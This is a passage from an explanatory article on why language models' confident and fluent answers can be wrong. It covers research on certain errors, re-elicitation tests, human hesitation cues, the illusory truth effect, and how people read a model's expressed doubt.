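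Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made on questions they could answer correctly were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The February study had found 10% to 40%.

These figures are shares of one kind of error, so they can sound more alarming than they are. On a set of trivia questions, Mistral 7B got about 5% of the questions it knew wrong under ordinary prompts, and it was certain of about 18% of those errors, judging by the first token's probability. Those certain errors amount to about 1% of the questions it knew. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, the figure was nearly 4%. Right answers still tended to be more certain than wrong ones, so token probability was of some use as a guide.

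Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had really known the answers or had just been lucky six times. They shifted each model's internal activity towards a pattern typical of its right answers, which supplies no new facts. On the trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors where the models seemed to know the answer, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions they had failed six times out of six. The difference supports separating the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

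Many of the same questions produced certain errors again when the researchers changed the introduction, so these errors weren't random noise either. For Mistral on the search-engine questions, the certain errors under different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random samples of its errors.

Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty less informative. In the February study, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. OpenAI found that GPT-4 similarly became less calibrated after reinforcement learning.

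Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain worked well on hallucinations in general but much worse on these. The performance of classifiers that use the model's internal activity dropped less, which fits other evidence that this activity can predict errors. Both studies used only open models from 2024 with at most 27 billion weights, so the rates may be quite different for the largest models in use now.

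### Asking the same question in other words

The Greenland error would probably disappear if somebody asked the question differently. Kim and colleagues use this to sort errors, with what they call a re-elicitation test. They ask a question in its original form and, if the answer is wrong, try up to 30 paraphrases of it, several instructions and five settings for the randomness of sampling. None of these changes may contain a hint. The results put each wrongly answered question into one of three classes:

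- A *semantic illusion* is an error that at least one of the variations corrects. The name comes from research on the Moses illusion.
- *Expressed uncertainty* means that no variation produces the right answer but at least one makes the model say that it is unsure or doesn't know.
- A *confabulation*, in this scheme, means that every answer is wrong and none shows any doubt.

In this scheme, only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. Confidence depends on the model's wording alone, so an answer can count as "confident" even if its tokens had a low probability.

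Kim and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and SimpleQA. They ran it once with instructions that asked only for an answer, and again with an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Class of error | Answer-only instructions | With an instruction inviting doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

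Adding one sentence to the instructions moved nearly all the confabulations into another class. The models could evidently express doubt about most of the questions they persistently got wrong, but didn't until they were invited to.

The large share of semantic illusions is less encouraging given how rarely the models answered these questions correctly. The median question in this class got a right answer from only 17% of the paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't make the right answer more likely by giving away information, but some right answers may still have been lucky guesses. More paraphrases can only move errors out of the confabulation class, so Kim and colleagues treat its size as an upper limit on how many of the right answers the model can't reach. The labels mostly settled after about ten paraphrases.

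They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave each method only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. These are the average results for the seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty.

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
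| Missed, with the instruction inviting doubt | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, answer-only instructions | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, with the instruction inviting doubt | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The two kinds of error differ most clearly in how often they can be corrected. These methods fixed nearly a third of the semantic illusions they detected and almost none of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better on confabulations but corrected only about 20%. That seems low for errors that are supposed to come from missing facts, and Kim and colleagues suggest the added material often didn't contain the fact the model lacked.

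The detection results are harder to interpret. The detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation to express doubt, but only 4% of the errors were still confabulations, and the seven methods varied enormously. Kim and colleagues also count it as a failure that the detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination by their definition. But they classify a question as expressed uncertainty if the model expressed doubt under *any* variation, so the answer the detector scored may have been false and stated without doubt, in which case flagging it was correct.

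The most useful part of the study concerns which signal works for which class.

| Class of error | Signal that suits it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | The model's own words | The doubt appears in the text under at least some wordings |
| Semantic illusion | Agreement between repeated answers | The model wavers between right and wrong |
| Confabulation | Internal activity | Nothing in the wording gives the error away |

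Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one, so the table is more useful as a guide to what to try than as a ranking. Simhi's work also gives a reason to qualify it. The Arctic fox error is a semantic illusion by the re-elicitation test, since the model gave the right animal when the question had a different introduction. Yet some errors of this kind had low semantic entropy, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer when the prompt stayed the same. A developer who wants to catch them should vary the wording between samples, not just the random seed.

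Few researchers have made these distinctions. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 77% used uncertainty to detect hallucinations or as a stand-in for them. Most of the papers that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had not checked whether rephrasing the question would be enough.

### Does training for fluency rule out any sign of truth?

Sceptics sometimes argue that a text's fluency can't be evidence of whether it is true, because developers train language models to write fluently. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whatever the text says. On this view, the model learns to write fluently even about things it knows nothing about, so its false statements are as fluent as its true ones.

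It is roughly right that a model's errors don't show in the rated naturalness of its text. Kim and colleagues say that current models are fluent by default, so sounding plausible no longer separates one answer from another. If 98% of a system's sentences get full marks for fluency, those marks can't separate its errors from its correct statements, because nearly all of both have the same score. But this applies to good models writing in languages common in their training data. Some systems in the plain-language competition wrote badly and were also wrong, so the training objective alone doesn't make fluency uninformative.

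The argument is also wrong about the training objective, because predicting real text takes more than fluency. Grammar is enough to predict that the sentence about the Eiffel Tower ends with a number, but predicting the right year requires information about the tower. People wrote most of the training text with some grounds for what they said, so a model that learns facts will predict it better than one that learns only style.

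The same training can therefore make a model's probabilities partly reflect what it knows, and the evidence suggests that it does. In Simhi's experiments, models on the whole gave higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, and semantic entropy does better than chance at detecting errors. Perplexity loses most of this information because it averages the few tokens that state a fact with the many that don't.

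Readers can't tell from the fluency of a good model's answer in English whether it is true, which matters because they tend to trust fluent text. A developer can find some of the errors by checking the token probabilities, and a user can find some by asking the same question in several ways. If the model has learned the wrong fact and repeats it every time, neither method will catch the error, and someone has to look the answer up.

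## What smooth delivery tells listeners and readers

People who trust fluent text are using a rule of thumb that works fairly well in conversation. People usually answer quickly when they know the answer, and tend to pause, say "um" or let their voice rise as if asking a question when they are unsure. Listeners notice these signs, but language models and some people can be fluent without any knowledge of the subject.

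### Hesitation before an answer

In 1993 Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark used Joseph Hart's method for measuring the feeling of knowing to study how people reveal doubt when they answer factual questions. *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2005) summarises Smith and Clark's finding that uncertain speakers took longer to answer, said "uh" and "um", used a rising tone, and added phrases such as "I guess". They may have been saving face, since a wrong answer is less embarrassing when given hesitantly.

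Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners can read these signs. They repeated Smith and Clark's study, then played the recorded responses to other people, who judged how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long pause or with a rising tone. But when the speaker had failed to answer, a long pause raised the rating. That makes sense because someone who says at once that she doesn't know the capital of Liechtenstein has probably never learned it, while someone who gives up after five seconds may well recognize Vaduz in a list.

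The voices might have differed in other ways too, so Brennan and Williams edited the recordings to put a pause of either one or five seconds before a response. The longer pause still had the same effects. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" lowered the ratings of answers further and raised those of non-answers further.

Faces show doubt as well. Krahmer and Swerts filmed 20 adults and 21 children aged seven or eight answering questions. When adults were uncertain, they hesitated, and they moved their eyebrows and pulled "funny faces" more often. The children showed similar signs, but less clearly. Other adults and children then watched the films and judged how certain the speakers were. They judged the adult speakers more accurately than the child speakers, and the adult judges did better than the child judges.

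It isn't clear how far speakers control these signs. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that people use "uh" and "um" as signals to comment on their own speech. If so, speakers can also leave them out. People also hesitate less when they can see the listener, according to *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, so the same pause may mean more face to face than on the telephone.

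Even a listener who read these signs perfectly would learn only how sure the speaker is. The students who wrongly gave Sydney as the capital of Australia were confident, so their delivery would not have revealed the mistake.

### People who speak smoothly without knowing

Practice can remove hesitation without adding knowledge. In the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin and colleagues hired an actor to lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and educators as "Dr Myron L. Fox", an expert on applying game theory to doctors' training. He knew nothing about the subject, and the researchers had coached him to fill the lecture with invented words, contradictions and conclusions that didn't follow. Most of the audience rated it favourably. The researchers didn't compare it with a competent lecture, so the study can't show how much the delivery contributed.

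Shana Carpenter and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in 2013. Students watched the same speaker give the same explanation of cat genetics, either smoothly or while slumped over her notes and stumbling. Those who saw the smooth version expected to remember much more than the other group expected to, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

Brain damage can also separate smooth speech from knowledge. A confabulating patient may describe without hesitation a meeting that never happened, because he believes it did. In Wernicke's aphasia, which usually follows damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe, speech keeps its normal rhythm and much of its grammar but often makes no sense. Patients may use the wrong words or invent new ones, and they have trouble understanding what other people say. Patients with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly but often know what they want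 to say. A listener who judged them by their pauses would underestimate how much they know, as people sometimes do with someone who stammers.

Chatbots are often compared to people with Wernicke's aphasia because both produce fluent language and get things wrong. In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) looked for a similarity in the internal activity of brains and language models. They scanned people's brains at rest, modelled the changing activity as a ball rolling over a landscape of valleys, and measured how long the ball stayed in each valley and how often it moved between them. In people with receptive aphasia, the category that includes Wernicke's, some moves were far more common than others. The researchers found similarly uneven patterns in four language models and concluded that the models process information in a way that resembles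 receptive aphasia.

The evidence for this is thin. Only six of the patients had Wernicke's aphasia. The other 46 in the receptive group had conduction aphasia, which mainly affects the ability to repeat words and usually leaves comprehension fairly good. Watanabe and colleagues report no significant difference between GPT-2 and the Wernicke's patients, but six people may be too few to reveal one. The models were also small or old, and one, ALBERT, analyses text rather than writing it.

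Watanabe and colleagues fed the models random input and never compared true answers with false ones, so their measure can't show what makes a model hallucinate. They accept that the causes in people and models may be quite different, and Watanabe said in a University of Tokyo press release, "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage." They also note that speech in Wernicke's aphasia is less coherent than a model's text, so listeners usually notice the disorder quickly.

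### Easy to read, easy to believe

Some printed sentences are easier to take in than others. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and several experiments suggest that people partly mistake it for truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true significantly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance.

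In 2008 Jochim Hansen and colleagues narrowed this result. They found that legibility affected how true people judged a statement to be when it changed from one statement to the next, so that an easy statement stood out against harder ones. If that is right, this effect does little to make a chatbot's answers seem true, because they are all equally easy to read.

A related claim, that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, has less support. In a well-known study of 40 students, those who read trick maths problems in a hard-to-read font solved more of them. In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled that study with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

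Repetition has a much more reliable effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate how likely statements were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of the statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the ratings of new statements didn't rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled the research in 2010 and found a moderate effect, between 0.39 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on whether they compared ratings of repeated statements with ratings of new ones or with earlier ratings of the same statements.

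In 2021 Emma Henderson and colleagues published a replication with 567 participants. They had fixed their methods and analysis in advance. Participants gave repeated statements an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The difference was largest when people saw a statement again within minutes, and it shrank over the following month but didn't disappear.

The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made people more likely to believe even statements that contradicted what they knew, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. As with Moses and the ark, people have the right information but don't always use it.

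*The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences* describes two experiments in which hesitations affected how true people thought a sentence was. A rising tone also had an effect, even in a sentence spoken without a stumble, which suggests that hesitations don't matter simply because an "um" makes a sentence harder to process. Listeners apparently worked out how certain the speaker was and judged the sentence accordingly, which is sensible when the speaker is a person.

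### What readers get from a model's answer

A language model doesn't hesitate involuntarily. Any delay before its answer depends on the computer, the load on it and how much reasoning the model writes first. The model generates the words "I think" the same way it generates any others. Its token probabilities contain some information about whether an answer is right, but users don't normally see them.

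*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answer trivia questions. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities. They then showed each person 40 questions, each with the model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

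This table gives the discrimination scores (0.5 is chance).

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Most participants knew little about these subjects, so they had to rely on how the explanation read. Specialists reading about their own field would probably do better.

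In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted longer explanations more, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

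Long answers can also make readers suspicious. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people look for doubtful passages in long answers, found that some participants took densely packed details or inconsistencies as a sign that something was wrong. They also looked for conflicts with what they already knew and for the kinds of statement they believed models often get wrong. However, the participants were thinking about uncertainty, while many users just want an answer. A reader without background knowledge can also only doubt everything, rather than pick out particular passages.

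Readers can't rely on distrusting text that seems machine-made, either. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts and found that people couldn't distinguish the writing of six families of models from human writing.

### Making models show doubt

One remedy is to have models express doubt in words, and people do respond to such words. Steyvers and colleagues had models say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and people's confidence in the answers rose or fell to match. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested expressions of doubt with 404 people answering medical questions. When the system's answers began with "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording like "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

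Showing doubt in other forms has worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some people saw only the answers. The others also saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on each word according to its token probability. Participants could search the web and open links.

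| What people saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty display |
|---|---|
| One score for the answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of outside sources |
| Shading on each word | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shading may have reassured people by making the unshaded words look safe. It is also crude, since it marks unexpected wording as well as doubtful facts. The drop in checking is more worrying, because a warning should encourage people to look things up.

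The main objection to displayed doubt is that it may be no more reliable than the answer. A model can write "I'm not sure" without any internal sign of error, and a reader can't tell whether there was one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and expresses doubt about 34 of its answers, and a user looks up only those 34.

| | Doubt that tracks errors | Doubt at random |
|---|---|---|
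| Wrong answers with doubt expressed | 20 | 10 |
| Right answers with doubt expressed | 14 | 24 |
| Wrong answers the user never checks | 10 | 20 |
| Share of the unchecked answers that are right | 85% | 70% |

(The numbers are invented, and the second column is rounded.) Random doubt is no better than picking 34 answers without reading them. It can be worse if the user assumes that an answer without a warning is safe. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with news headlines. When they put warnings on some of the false headlines, people became more likely to believe the false ones without warnings.

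The wording models use by default seems to be a poor guide to whether they have grounds for what they say. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. It also cites a study in which models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were.

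A model told to express doubt may invent a reason for it. One question in Steyvers and colleagues' study was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to sound sure and be brief, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is also false (momentum is).

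So the objection is a good one against doubt that comes only from an instruction, but it is weaker if developers tie the wording to a measured signal. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgments where the wording had matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used a model that worked this way throughout, and people might trust such a model's warnings more after seeing them proved right.

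Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. This isn't surprising, because if a model is 40% sure of one option out of four, the other three average 20% each. A reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer. Knowing that the model is unsure helps people who can look the answer up, ask somebody or decide not to act on it.

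Having a model express doubt according to its confidence also doesn't help with errors it is certain of, like those Simhi and colleagues found. It would state these with the words "I am sure", and readers who had learned to rely on its wording would be more likely to believe them.

Readers may not take words for probability as the writer intended. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported that people in 24 countries generally read the panel's phrases as closer to 50% than it meant. People came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the numbers next to the words.
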